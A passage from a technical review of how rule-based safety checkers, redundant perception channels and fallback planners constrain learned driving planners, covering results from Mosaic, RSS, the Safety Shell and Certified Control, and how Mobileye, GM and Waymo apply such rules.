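|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed as published | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive* as published | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with the verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive* with the verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with the verifier | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

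The verifier cuts collisions from 40 to 16. Adding the second planner makes no real difference to collisions, but it raises the average score. It also reduces the number of scenes that score zero to 17, compared with 28 for PDM-Closed alone and 23 for FlowDrive* alone.

Both published planners already had an emergency brake, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s². The shared verifier works at all speeds and brakes at 8 m/s². With two seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle, a car at speed v has a distance of 2v available and needs v²/(2b) to stop when braking at b. Ignoring any delay, it can therefore stop in time only if v is at most 4b, which is 16 m/s with the weaker brake and 32 m/s with the stronger one. The experiment does not separate the effect of the stricter check from that of the stronger brake, and a wet road would reduce the improvement.

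Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions. In five, the car started in or just before an unavoidable crash. Another five involved ghost objects or unstable detections in the recordings, and the benchmark wrongly counted two more as the car's fault. They attribute the other four to the constant-speed prediction and noisy perception. If the 40 collisions without the verifier include the same twelve artefacts, the verifier prevented 24 of the 28 genuine collisions.

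The verifier rejected FlowDrive*'s proposal in 0.37% of time steps and PDM-Closed's in 0.45%. It rejected both in 0.12% (197 of 166,806 steps), about 70 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The rule-based planner failed in about a third of the steps where the learned planner failed. A second planner is a useful backup, but the two tend to fail in the same hard situations.

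### Other filters for learned planners

Guan and colleagues note that most published work on end-to-end driving reports better benchmark results but offers no formal guarantees. They expect practical systems to need run-time limits, and several recent projects add such limits to existing planners.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) leaves the planner unchanged and trains no new network. It refines the planner's trajectory, checks whether the car's outline would overlap with anything, and can intervene again when the car carries out the commands. Its evaluation uses CARLA. *SanDRA* (2025) has a language model make driving decisions and uses reachable sets to remove options that could lead to a collision or violate a safe distance.

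*Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback manoeuvres in parallel and makes the smallest change to the planner's command that keeps a suitable one available. A filter with a single fallback has to reject any command from which that fallback could not recover, even if another manoeuvre would work. The method failed less often than single-fallback filters in simulations that included a change of grip on a motorway, and it also ran on a small rover among pedestrians. Its guarantee depends on having certified fallbacks.

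Rules can also be applied before the learned model chooses a trajectory. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that generates a varied set of trajectories, removes the unsafe ones with a simple filter, and lets a learned model choose among the rest. Because the model can choose only trajectories that have passed the filter, the car does not need to replace its choice suddenly.

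*DriveVer* (2026) replaces the rules with a second network, which evaluates a planner's trajectory and guides its improvement. In one example, it moved a path away from parked vehicles and towards the middle of the lane. A learned verifier can assess qualities that are hard to write as rules, and it may improve the driving. But it doesn't provide the explicit limits of a safety envelope, because nobody can state in advance what it will accept.

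### Wrong predictions

A collision check is only as good as its assumptions about where other road users will go. Using the planner's own predictions is convenient, but *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* points out that the check then inherits their limitations. If the network wrongly predicts that the van will slow down, it will propose pulling out, and a checker that uses the same prediction will approve the trajectory.

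Reachable sets cover many possible futures instead of one, but they assume that people obey the law. In Pek's pedestrian scene, the law forbade crossing in front of the car, so under the usual assumptions the program would have treated the road ahead as free. The pedestrian was looking at a phone, and Pek removed the assumption for this person before they stepped out. He suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions, but that would bring back some of the guesswork the method was meant to remove.

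Two of the experts at the Science Media Centre objected to this point. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted that a car's sensors could detect someone looking at a phone. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex asked how the system would detect nearby children. Dropping the assumption for every pedestrian would avoid the problem, but the car would then slow down beside every busy pavement.

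McDermid also warned that a checker sharing the planner's sensors may work from the same wrong data. Solving this requires a separate perception channel, since a better collision test would still use the same data.

### Flicker between plans

Because a checker makes a new decision at every step, the car can switch back and forth between the planner and the fallback. One of Pek's planners, which ignored other traffic, kept accelerating towards the pedestrian, and the safety layer kept slowing the car down. At the junction, the same planner made the car brake at up to 6 m/s². Every executed trajectory was safe, but passengers and following drivers would notice the changes.

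Switching between two good planners can also lower performance. In four of the fourteen nuPlan scene types, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better of its two planners. Le Large and colleagues explain that this happened because one planner was consistently stronger in those scenes and Mosaic occasionally switched to the other.

One remedy is to return control to the planner only after the danger has passed by a comfortable margin, as some of the RSS-based designs do. Another is to tune the switch itself, as *Bridging the Gap* (Goldsztejn and Brafman, 2024) does for an indoor robot. The robot switches to a slow, simple planner when an obstacle comes within a radius that grows with the robot's speed. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects settings, adjusted the radius to reduce the number of switches and critical situations.

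In a simulated hospital, the switch reduced the share of critical situations, in which the robot was less than 30 centimetres from an obstacle, from 11.4% to 3.5%. In 18 trials with a real robot, people had to intervene less often than with a conventional planner. The robot still tended to oscillate, and a car at motorway speed has less room to do so than a robot in a corridor.

### Planners that lean on the checker

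If a planner learns by trial and error while the checker is active, the checker prevents the crashes that the planner's bad proposals would have caused. Unless the reward penalises rejections, training then does nothing to discourage those proposals. Goldsztejn and Brafman trained their planner first and tuned the switch afterwards, partly to keep the planner from exploiting the fallback.

A developer who looks only at collisions and speed can prefer a worse planner that relies on the checker. In the pedestrian scene, Pek's planner that ignored other road users averaged 6.36 m/s, while the one that accounted for them averaged 6.09 m/s.

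Developers can come to rely on the checker too. Vitelli and colleagues conclude from their simulations that SafetyNet makes it possible to deploy even immature planners safely. This would speed up development, but a weak planner depends on the checker much more often, and nothing else protects the car from dangers the checker does not cover. The rejection rate is therefore worth tracking alongside the collision rate. If the rejection rate rises after a software update, the planner has become worse, even if there have been no collisions yet.

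### When the fallback is unsafe

Mosaic's emergency stop is the only trajectory that doesn't have to pass the verifier. The car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². This last resort is simple and predictable, but on a bend it takes the car out of its lane. The braking rate is also the hardest that the first RSS example allows for in a front car, so a driver following at exactly the safe distance would have no margin left.

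Reachable-set methods also verify the fallback, including where it ends, but the result depends on which places count as safe. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University objected that the method treats stationary cars as safe, though in many cases, such as on British motorways, they clearly are not. Chrisley criticised the restriction to lawful trajectories, because a minor traffic offence might sometimes prevent a serious crash.

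SafetyNet's candidates all follow the lane, so if a crashed lorry blocks it, the only candidate that passes the checks may be a stop, which leaves the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a recovery planner for such cases, where rejecting proposals is not enough to restore safe progress. A car that swerves into an exit lane to avoid a collision may pass every local test and still be unable to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a command still allows the vehicle to complete its trip, for example by reaching its checkpoints without using up its remaining budget.

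## Separate perception channels and how disagreements are settled

Neither RSS nor a trajectory check can stop the car from merging in front of a van that its sensors have missed, even if every component works as designed. Failures without a broken component are common in road tests. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, cite an analysis of disengagements, the moments when an automated test car stops driving itself. The analysis attributed 14% of them to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, which are design limits that a particular situation exposes. These include bad planning as well as bad perception.

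### Misses and ghosts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count a perception error as safety-critical only if it changes whether the situation is judged dangerous. They call the error a miss if it makes a dangerous situation look safe, and a ghost if it makes a safe one look dangerous. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* gives the example of an object that the sensors overlook 50 metres off the side of the road, which does not count because the car would not have reacted to it anyway. But if the sensors detect the van and place it 120 metres back instead of 20, that still counts as a miss.

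Mobileye and Intel texts differ on how much ghosts matter. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast of Intel argues that needless braking is uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it dangerous when the car is moving fast and someone is close behind. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated that if a car at 130 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for a ghost that lasts one second, a severe collision follows only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. At that speed, 20 metres is a gap of about half a second, which is illegal in many countries but not unusual.

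A developer can reduce misses by making the system report objects on weaker evidence, but this produces more ghosts. Reducing both at once takes better sensors and software, or more channels.

### A camera channel and a radar-lidar channel

Most self-driving cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The usual practice, sensor fusion, combines data from all the sensors into one model of the surroundings, called a world model. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors used this way complement each other but don't back each other up, because the world model relies on all of them. Mud on the front camera or a metal plate that interferes with the radar can then make the whole model wrong.

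Mobileye's alternative, which it calls True Redundancy, divides the sensors into a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel. Each has to detect everything relevant to driving and builds its own world model, and RSS applies to each model separately. To show that either channel could drive alone, the company ran one fleet of test cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. In the complete car, the camera channel is the backbone and the other is the backup. (The separation cannot be total. Neither radar nor lidar measures the colour of a traffic light, for example.)

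A car with two perception channels needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose the channels fail independently, and each has probability e of missing a real danger and the same probability of reporting a ghost, a danger that isn't there. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports danger, the probability of a miss falls to e², but the probability of braking for a ghost nearly doubles, to 2e − e². If it brakes only when both channels report danger, ghosts become rare and misses nearly double.

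Weast's calculation uses the first rule and ignores ghosts. Each channel has an MTBF of 10,000 hours, so the calculation gives the pair an MTBF of 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million hours. Strictly, the multiplication gives the chance that both channels fail within the same hour, which is one in 100 million. This estimate is too pessimistic for errors that last a fraction of a second, because two of them in the same hour will rarely overlap, and too optimistic for failures that last several hours, as they might in a snowstorm.

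### Two votes out of three

A third channel makes it possible to reduce misses and ghosts together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that the car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of three channels do. The vote goes wrong if exactly two channels fail, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three do, which has probability e³. The sum is

3e² − 2e³

If each channel fails once in 1,000 cases, the vote fails about three times in a million. The same formula applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6e².

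This is the basis for Mobileye's claim that about 10⁵ hours of test data can replace 10⁹. To reach one safety-critical error per billion hours, 6e² must equal 10⁻⁹, which makes e about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Each channel can then produce at most one miss and one ghost every 77,000 hours. A developer who wants 95% confidence needs about three times as many hours without a failure, which is still on the order of 10⁵. Recordings are good enough for this test because what the sensors detect depends only slightly on how the car drives.

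Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, reached a similar result from German accident statistics. Under their most lenient assumptions, a single perception system would need 15 billion kilometres without a fatal error to show that it is safe enough. With two independent systems, either of which can detect a road user alone, each would need about 260,000 kilometres, which cuts the combined distance by a factor of nearly 29,000.

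### Channels that fail together

All these savings depend on the channels failing independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relax this requirement slightly by allowing the probability that two channels fail together to be up to ce², where c is a constant. The bound for the vote then becomes 3ce². They expect c to be small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Metal objects can mislead radar but not a camera, and bad weather affects a camera far more than radar. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, so their errors would differ. A lidar channel that reported danger everywhere would make the car slow down, and a needless stop at low speed does little harm.

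But c can be large even if the channels share a problem only rarely. Suppose that each of three channels misses something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and that all these misses happen during the 1% of hours with heavy fog. In fog, each channel then fails once in 100 hours. Even if the channels fail independently in fog, all three will fail together far more often than if their failures were independent across all hours.

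| Event, within one hour | Fully independent channels | All failures in 1% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| One given channel fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two given channels both fail | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| The two-of-three vote fails | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 336,000 |

The vote fails a hundred times as often, so c is 100. The correlation between two channels' failures is only about 0.01, but it matters because the failures are so rare. If each channel fails with probability e and the correlation is r, two channels fail together with probability e² + re(1 − e). As e gets smaller, the first term shrinks much faster than the second, so the correlation accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

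Testing the channels one by one cannot reveal this. In 100,000 hours of recordings, each channel would fail about ten times. Even if c were 100, the expected number of hours in which two given channels both fail would be 0.1, so a developer would most likely find none, as they would if c were 1. The data saving therefore depends on an assumption about c that would take millions of hours to check.

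Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between networks' errors directly, though on much simpler tasks. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, and varied how much the networks had in common. Even when the networks had separate training data, different designs and different starting weights, their errors had a correlation of about 0.60. At that level, a second network removes only about 40% of the first one's failures. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

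They also imitated different sensors by showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different side. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to achieve the savings expected from independence. The 0.60 figure does not apply to cars, because these networks fail far more often than a driving system is allowed to, and a badly written digit is hard for any network to read. The comparison still favours Mobileye's use of different sensors over several networks that share one camera.

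Sensors can also share weaknesses. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, review studies in which dust degraded both lidar and radar, and others in which temperature changes shifted the calibration of both. Mobileye puts these two sensors in the same channel, so such a fault would leave the camera channel intact. In a scheme that gives each sensor one vote, the same fault could disable the majority. Possenti and colleagues also point out that research has largely neglected combinations of faults. They released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, which could help developers test whether a second channel still works under conditions that disable the first.

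Rare objects can also make several channels fail together. An overturned trailer may be missing from every channel's training data, even if their sensors are very different. Mosaic's learned and rule-based planners likewise tended to fail together. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

### A vote needs a yes-or-no question

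Three channels always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the situation is dangerous, but they can all disagree about where the lane is. One channel might place the centre of the lane 30 centimetres to the car's left, another 10 centimetres to its right and a third 50 centimetres to its left. Averaging the estimates can be worse than choosing any one of them. Where a motorway splits, for example, the average of the left and right branches leads into the barrier.

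In the Mobileye presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz propose Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) for such cases. The Primary estimates where the lane is. The Guardian answers a yes-or-no question, whether that estimate is valid, instead of estimating the lane itself. If the Guardian judges the estimate valid, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the estimate of a third system, the Fallback.

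If each system fails independently with probability e, the result can be wrong in three ways:

1. The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it. The probability is e².
2. The Primary is wrong and the Guardian rejects it, but the Fallback is also wrong. The probability is e²(1 − e).
3. The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong. The probability is again e²(1 − e).

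The sum is e² + 2e²(1 − e) = 3e² − 2e³. This is the same as the formula for the vote because the three cases cover every way at least two of the three systems can fail.

The roles match those in the Simplex architecture, but PGF does not need a verified checker or fallback. It can therefore be used for perception, where nobody can write down a specification to verify. All three systems may be neural networks, as long as they rarely fail together, so the result depends entirely on the independence of their failures.

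The formula also gives the Guardian's two kinds of error the same probability, which hides a difference between them. Suppose the Primary fails once in 1,000 cases and the Fallback once in 100, while the Guardian rejects one in 1,000 good estimates and accepts one in ten bad ones. The combination then fails about 1.2 times in 10,000, and in more than four-fifths of those failures the Guardian has accepted a bad estimate. In this example, the mediocre Fallback does little damage, but the Guardian's failure to catch bad estimates undoes much of the benefit of combining the channels.

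TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar scheme that the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed in 2020. It has a Primary, a Monitor and a Fallback, and the Monitor checks the Fallback's output as well as the Primary's. A fourth part, the Decision System, passes on whichever output the Monitor has approved. PGF implicitly includes this part too, since something has to do the switching, and if it fails, the other three systems are of no use. Kopetz's design therefore divides it into two units and builds them with established fail-safe technology. Each of the other three systems counts as wholly failed if any part of it fails, and may then send any output. Engineers at TTTech Auto checked every combination of failures in this model by computer and found the architecture safe. Their analysis covers how failures spread between units, but does not estimate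 how often a Primary and a Monitor overlook the same van.

### Training one network on all the sensors

A developer could avoid voting by training one network to combine the data from every sensor. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that this can lose much of the benefit of having several sensors. They call the problem shortcut learning and illustrate it with a small mathematical model.

The correct answer, y, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Radar and lidar are easy to read. They supply x₁ = y·r₁ and x₂ = y·r₂, where each r is an error term that equals −1 with probability e and +1 otherwise. The camera is just as accurate but harder to read. It supplies two coin tosses, x₄ and x₅, each of which is +1 or −1, and a third number:

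x₃ = y·r₃·x₄·x₅

Multiplying all three camera numbers cancels the coin tosses and leaves y·r₃, which is correct with probability 1 − e. Any one or two of the numbers alone carry no information about y.

If a developer trains a small network for each sensor and takes a majority vote, the error is of order e². According to the theorem, joint training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights a few examples at a time, gets stuck at an error of e for a time of about T/e, where T is the time needed to learn the camera alone. If e is one in 1,000, joint training stays stuck for about 1,000 times T.

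This may be because the network has little to gain from learning the harder multiplication. If it has learned to use only radar and lidar, it is wrong when both are wrong, with probability e². When they disagree, with probability 2e(1 − e), it has to guess and is wrong half the time. Its total error rate is e² + e(1 − e) = e, the same as a single sensor's. The camera could settle the disagreements, but they make up only about two in every 1,000 training examples, and the network is already right in nearly all the others.

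The theorem describes a delay in training, not a limit on what one network can compute. A developer might avoid the delay by training the camera part first or by hiding the radar and lidar data in some examples, but the theorem covers neither method. The camera in the model is also an extreme case. Parts of a real image are informative on their own, so a network can improve at reading images step by step. The model also assumes independent sensor errors, so the advantage it gives to separate training would shrink if fog affected all three sensors. The theorem does not apply to camera-only end-to-end systems, such as Tesla's, which have no easier sensor to rely on. It does give developers of networks that combine several sensors good reason to test how well the network drives with one sensor switched off.

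### What the car does after a disagreement

Voting and PGF determine which world model to trust, but the car also needs a way to keep driving. Hanselaar and colleagues compared several designs in simulation, including their own, the Safety Shell. In the simplest design, a monitor checks the planner's trajectory against a second world model and stops the car if it predicts a collision. A fused design lets the planner use only the space that both world models show as free. The RSS design has one planner and three world models, and restricts the car's commands if they would violate RSS according to any of the three.

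The Safety Shell consists of two or three complete channels, each with its own world model and planner. It tests every planner's trajectory against every world model and calculates how long the car could follow that trajectory before only emergency braking would avoid an unacceptable risk. The car normally follows the preferred channel. As the time runs out, it switches to another channel whose trajectory is safe, and brakes hard only if no channel has one.

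In one run, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second correctly placed the pedestrian at the edge and about to cross. According to the second channel's world model, the first channel's trajectory left 1.6 seconds before emergency braking would be necessary. The car kept following that trajectory because the threshold for switching to the second channel was 1.5 seconds. It switched a tenth of a second later and drove on safely. The short wait gives a channel time to correct a brief error, which reduces switching back and forth between plans.

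Hanselaar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. The table shows how often the car crashed and how often it reached its destination when one or two channels missed a pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle. The last column shows the average peak braking when one channel reported a ghost pedestrian in the lane.

| Design | One channel misses: crashed / arrived | Two channels miss: crashed / arrived | Ghost: arrived | Ghost: peak braking (m/s²) |
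|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a second world model | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Fused free space | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% | 0.6 |
| RSS with three world models | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% | 8 |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% | 0.2 |

A car with a single channel crashed every time that channel missed the object. Adding a second world model always prevented these crashes, but every two-channel design still crashed when both channels missed the object. A third channel helped, although the Safety Shell's third channel could drive at no more than 50 km/h.

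The RSS design was as safe as the three-channel Safety Shell but less able to keep driving. It stopped behind a pedestrian walking in the lane because it had no second planner to find a way around them. It also braked at 8 m/s² for the ghost, while the Safety Shell hardly braked.

These results apply to a version of RSS in which one channel is enough to trigger braking. Under the two-of-three vote that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, a ghost object in one channel would have had no effect. But when two channels missed the pedestrian, they would have outvoted the one that was right.

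In another test, one channel missed a pedestrian in the lane and the other missed a vehicle alongside. Each channel's trajectory was therefore unsafe according to the other's world model. The two-channel Safety Shell braked hard, let the vehicle pass and then overtook the pedestrian. The fused design handled the situation more smoothly because its planner had both objects in one world model from the start. Combining world models before planning can thus be better than choosing between finished plans, at least when each channel detects something the other misses.

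Hanselaar and colleagues chose the errors and made most of them last for the whole run, so the percentages are not estimates of crash rates. They also gave every channel an equally good world model, although backup channels are usually simpler. They warn against generalising from ten tests to all traffic.

### From perception errors to crashes

Most misses do not end in a crash, because the lane ahead is empty or the overlooked vehicle is pulling away. Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, estimated how many do. Their model assumes that RSS takes care of planning errors and multiplies two numbers:

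crash rate = rate of severe perception errors × share of time in which such an error would cause a crash

For the second number they used 150 hours of drone recordings from German motorways. They counted a situation as potentially dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the time to collision with it was below five seconds. The share of such situations was 31% at 80 to 100 km/h and fell to 12% above 130 km/h, with an average of 19.9%. Roughly one severe miss in five would therefore lead to a crash.

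Oboril and colleagues used this to calculate how good perception has to be. Human drivers on German motorways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries about every 130,000 hours. For a car to average ten million hours between such accidents, its perception can produce at most one severe miss every two million hours. A two-of-three vote would achieve this if the channels were independent and each had one severe miss about every 2,400 hours. If fog or a similar condition raised c to 100, each channel's severe misses would have to be ten times rarer.

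They also worked in the other direction, from a detector's misses to a crash rate, using a lidar detector common in research. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it produced three severe misses lasting 17 frames in all. From these, the model estimated one severe crash every 0.4 hours. This figure is an illustration, not a forecast for any real car. It counts each frame as a separate miss; counting the three events instead would give one crash about every 2.3 hours. It also assumes that every overlooked vehicle is standing still, and combines recordings from one set of roads with traffic data from another.

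The multiplication is valid only if perception is no more likely to fail in dangerous situations than in harmless ones, which is questionable. A lorry lying on its side across the motorway is both unusually dangerous and unusually hard to recognise. If such cases are common among severe misses, more than one in five of those misses will end in a crash.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) also models planning errors. The simulated car switches at random between fast and slow driving, between junctions and open road, and between situations that do and do not require braking, at rates taken from recorded traffic. The probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1% when perception missed one hazard in 1,000 and planning was perfect. It was 1.2% when perception was perfect and the planner, including its safety monitor,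 failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in hazardous situations.

Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planner's reliability, but the comparison is lopsided. In the perception test, the car always detected an overlooked hazard, after an average of one to three seconds, and no accident could happen before then. The test did not include a van that stays invisible until the collision. The result supports the more modest conclusion that extra perception channels can't make up for a planner and checker that respond badly even when perception is correct.

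### Requiring sensor evidence for each plan

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, doesn't intervene without need, and prevents collisions across a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't do all three. Automatic emergency braking is simple but may brake too late. RSS can intervene at the right moments, but only by relying on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify. A monitor with its own simplified perception would have trouble in snow, for instance. If it brakes when 10% of the lidar points are close, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road, but if it waits for 90%, it will miss a motorcycle.

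Their solution relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main system, which may contain any neural network, must send the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action. The sensor digitally signs its readings, so the main system can choose which ones to include but cannot invent or alter them.

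To continue straight ahead in snow, the main system removes the lidar points that it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest. Each remaining point is evidence that the laser beam travelled freely as far as the place where it was reflected. The monitor then makes three checks:

1. Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
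3. The gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

If all three checks pass, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the main system misclassifies an obstacle as snow and removes the obstacle's points, this leaves a hole in the grid and the third check fails.

The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system's snow filtering and the libraries it uses. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code carries out the checks, and used an automated solver to confirm, for up to 100 lidar points, that the checks rule out an obstacle. They then tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti when the way was clear. When they altered the filter so that it wrongly removed plastic cables standing in for fallen branches,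 the monitor rejected the certificate.

The guarantee covers only size and distance. A paper bag leaves the same hole in the lidar points as a rock of the same size, and a thin pole can fit between the points. If a bug keeps the main system from producing a valid certificate, the car stops on a clear road, which may be dangerous. The monitor also relies on the lidar, so it would miss an obstacle that a sensor fault removed from the readings. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could have its own additional sensor, which would restore some of the protection of a separate channel.

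*Planning to Stop* (2026) lists *Certified Control* alongside proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with evidence of its safety that a computer can check independently. The paper applies the same separation of proposing and checking to robots that must stop.

Jackson and colleagues regard end-to-end networks as the hardest case for their approach, which requires a design whose decisions can be justified by a logical argument. A network that turns pixels directly into a trajectory produces no such argument. A separate program could still select lidar points to support the trajectory, since the three checks do not depend on how the planner chose it. This would work for showing that the road ahead is clear, but it is much harder to say which readings would prove that the van's driver will give way.

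## Where production systems place their rules

Companies that build self-driving cars rarely publish their software, so most of what outsiders know about its rules comes from company posts, keynotes and interviews. According to these sources, explicit rules can limit the output of a learned planner, as RSS and trajectory checkers do, or make up a second, classical driving program that runs beside the learned one. Rules can also be built into the reward used in training, in which case they don't run in the car. Some companies combine these methods, while Tesla and Wayve disclose no rule layer in the car.

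| Company | What proposes the movement | Where explicit rules act | What follows a rejection | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Planner trained by simulated self-play | On the planner's output | RSS proper response | Robotaxis in testing, services planned |
| GM | Network with shared encoders | On the trajectory and in training | Not disclosed | No launch date |
| Waymo | Generative model | On the trajectory and in training | Not disclosed | Driverless |
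| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | End-to-end model | In a second stack | The classical stack drives | Supervised, US and German launches under way |
| Tesla | Single end-to-end network | None disclosed in the car | Not applicable | Driverless in three cities, supervised elsewhere |
| Wayve | Single end-to-end network | None disclosed in the car | Not applicable | Supervised rides in London |

"Supervised" means a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The industry calls this Level 2 in consumer cars.

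### Mobileye: rules in the fast layer

Mobileye's rule layer is easier to examine than the others because the company has published the definitions and proofs of RSS. Mobileye's *Compound AI: The framework powering scalable autonomy* (2025) describes a compound AI system, made of several specialised components instead of one network. RSS supplies the safety principles that Mobileye thinks the car does not need to learn.

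The parts around RSS rely heavily on learning. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a fast layer and a slow layer. The fast layer handles steering, braking and lane keeping dozens of times per second, and includes the safety rules. The slow layer is a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together. It advises the planner about the scene but does not produce trajectories or control the car.

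*Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) gives the example of a police officer who blocks a lane and signals to the car. The safety rules are enough to keep the car from hitting the officer, but the slow layer has to recognise that the officer is giving an instruction. It can then change the planner's priorities, for example by making the car more cautious or more likely to yield, and the planner calculates a new trajectory.

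Mobileye uses this division to keep generative models, which can hallucinate, out of safety-critical control. If the slow layer misunderstands the officer, it gives the planner bad advice, but RSS still limits what the car can do. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, therefore does not consider the slow layer safety-critical, and suggests that some of its work could run in the cloud. This is reasonable for the dangers that RSS covers, but if the officer is keeping traffic away from a fallen power line, a car that misreads the signal could drive over the line without violating any RSS distance.

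Mobileye trains its planner with a method called Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI). Simulated cars, buses and pedestrians share real road layouts, and the planner learns how its actions change what the others do. The simulator represents road users directly instead of generating realistic camera images, so it can run quickly. Developers can also make rare dangers common in the simulation. According to Schwiger, Shashua says the system can run a billion hours of training overnight.

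That is also the number of hours between fatal accidents that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed as a target. But a night of simulation is not evidence that a car meets the target, because real people may behave differently from the simulated ones, and a simulator that skips the camera images does not test whether the cameras would have detected the van. Neither Mobileye's post nor Schwiger describes the reward used in training or reports how often RSS has to restrict the trained planner. Outsiders can check the mathematics of the limits, but not how much the planner depends on them.

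The company's driverless system, Mobileye Drive, is intended for Volkswagen's electric ID. Buzz van. In January 2026, Mobileye announced that the first deployments would be in the United States that year, followed by Europe. Volkswagen's mobility company MOIA aims to have more than 100,000 self-driving vehicles by 2033. Popa (2026) reports in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that Mobileye also plans to run a service itself. The company's technology is in more than 230 million cars, but that figure covers all its products, including ordinary driver assistance, so it gives little indication of experience with this design.

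### GM: guardrails that share the planner's perception

General Motors also calls its design compound AI. As Agarwal describes it, shared encoders turn the sensor data into an internal numerical representation, and a decoder turns this into a human-readable map and list of tracked objects. The trajectory generator receives both the readable output and the internal representation, so it could in principle respond to signals that the object list omits, such as flashing headlights. Guardrails then test the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

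Agarwal contrasts this with an end-to-end model with guardrails added around it. Agarwal accepts that guardrails make the car safer, but says the network inside remains hard to inspect and validate and still needs a lot of data. The criticism is sound, because if a guardrail stops the car from pulling out in front of the van, engineers still do not know whether the network failed to detect the van or detected it and misjudged the gap. GM's readable object list could help them find out.

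But the list comes from the same encoders that feed the trajectory generator, so if they miss the van, a guardrail that relies on the list will miss it too. Agarwal describes no separate perception channel that would catch this error. A guardrail added to an end-to-end model could be better at catching it if the guardrail had its own radar, even though the model would be harder to understand.

GM plans to base its whole range on this one design, from basic driver assistance to driverless private cars, with different capabilities and safety requirements for each. Agarwal presents it as a solution for 99% of everyday driving and leaves rare situations to further research. The post contains no test results or launch date. It also doesn't explain what the car does when a guardrail rejects a trajectory, so nobody outside GM can assess whether the fallback is safe.

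### Waymo: a checker that also uses AI

Waymo carries passengers without a driver and has covered more than 200 million miles this way. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model that the company trains end to end. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear.

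Both parts feed a decoder that predicts other road users' movements and generates the car's trajectory. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. A separate onboard layer verifies the smaller model's trajectories. Like GM, Waymo has its model produce readable objects and road features alongside the internal representation, partly so that other software can check the model's output.

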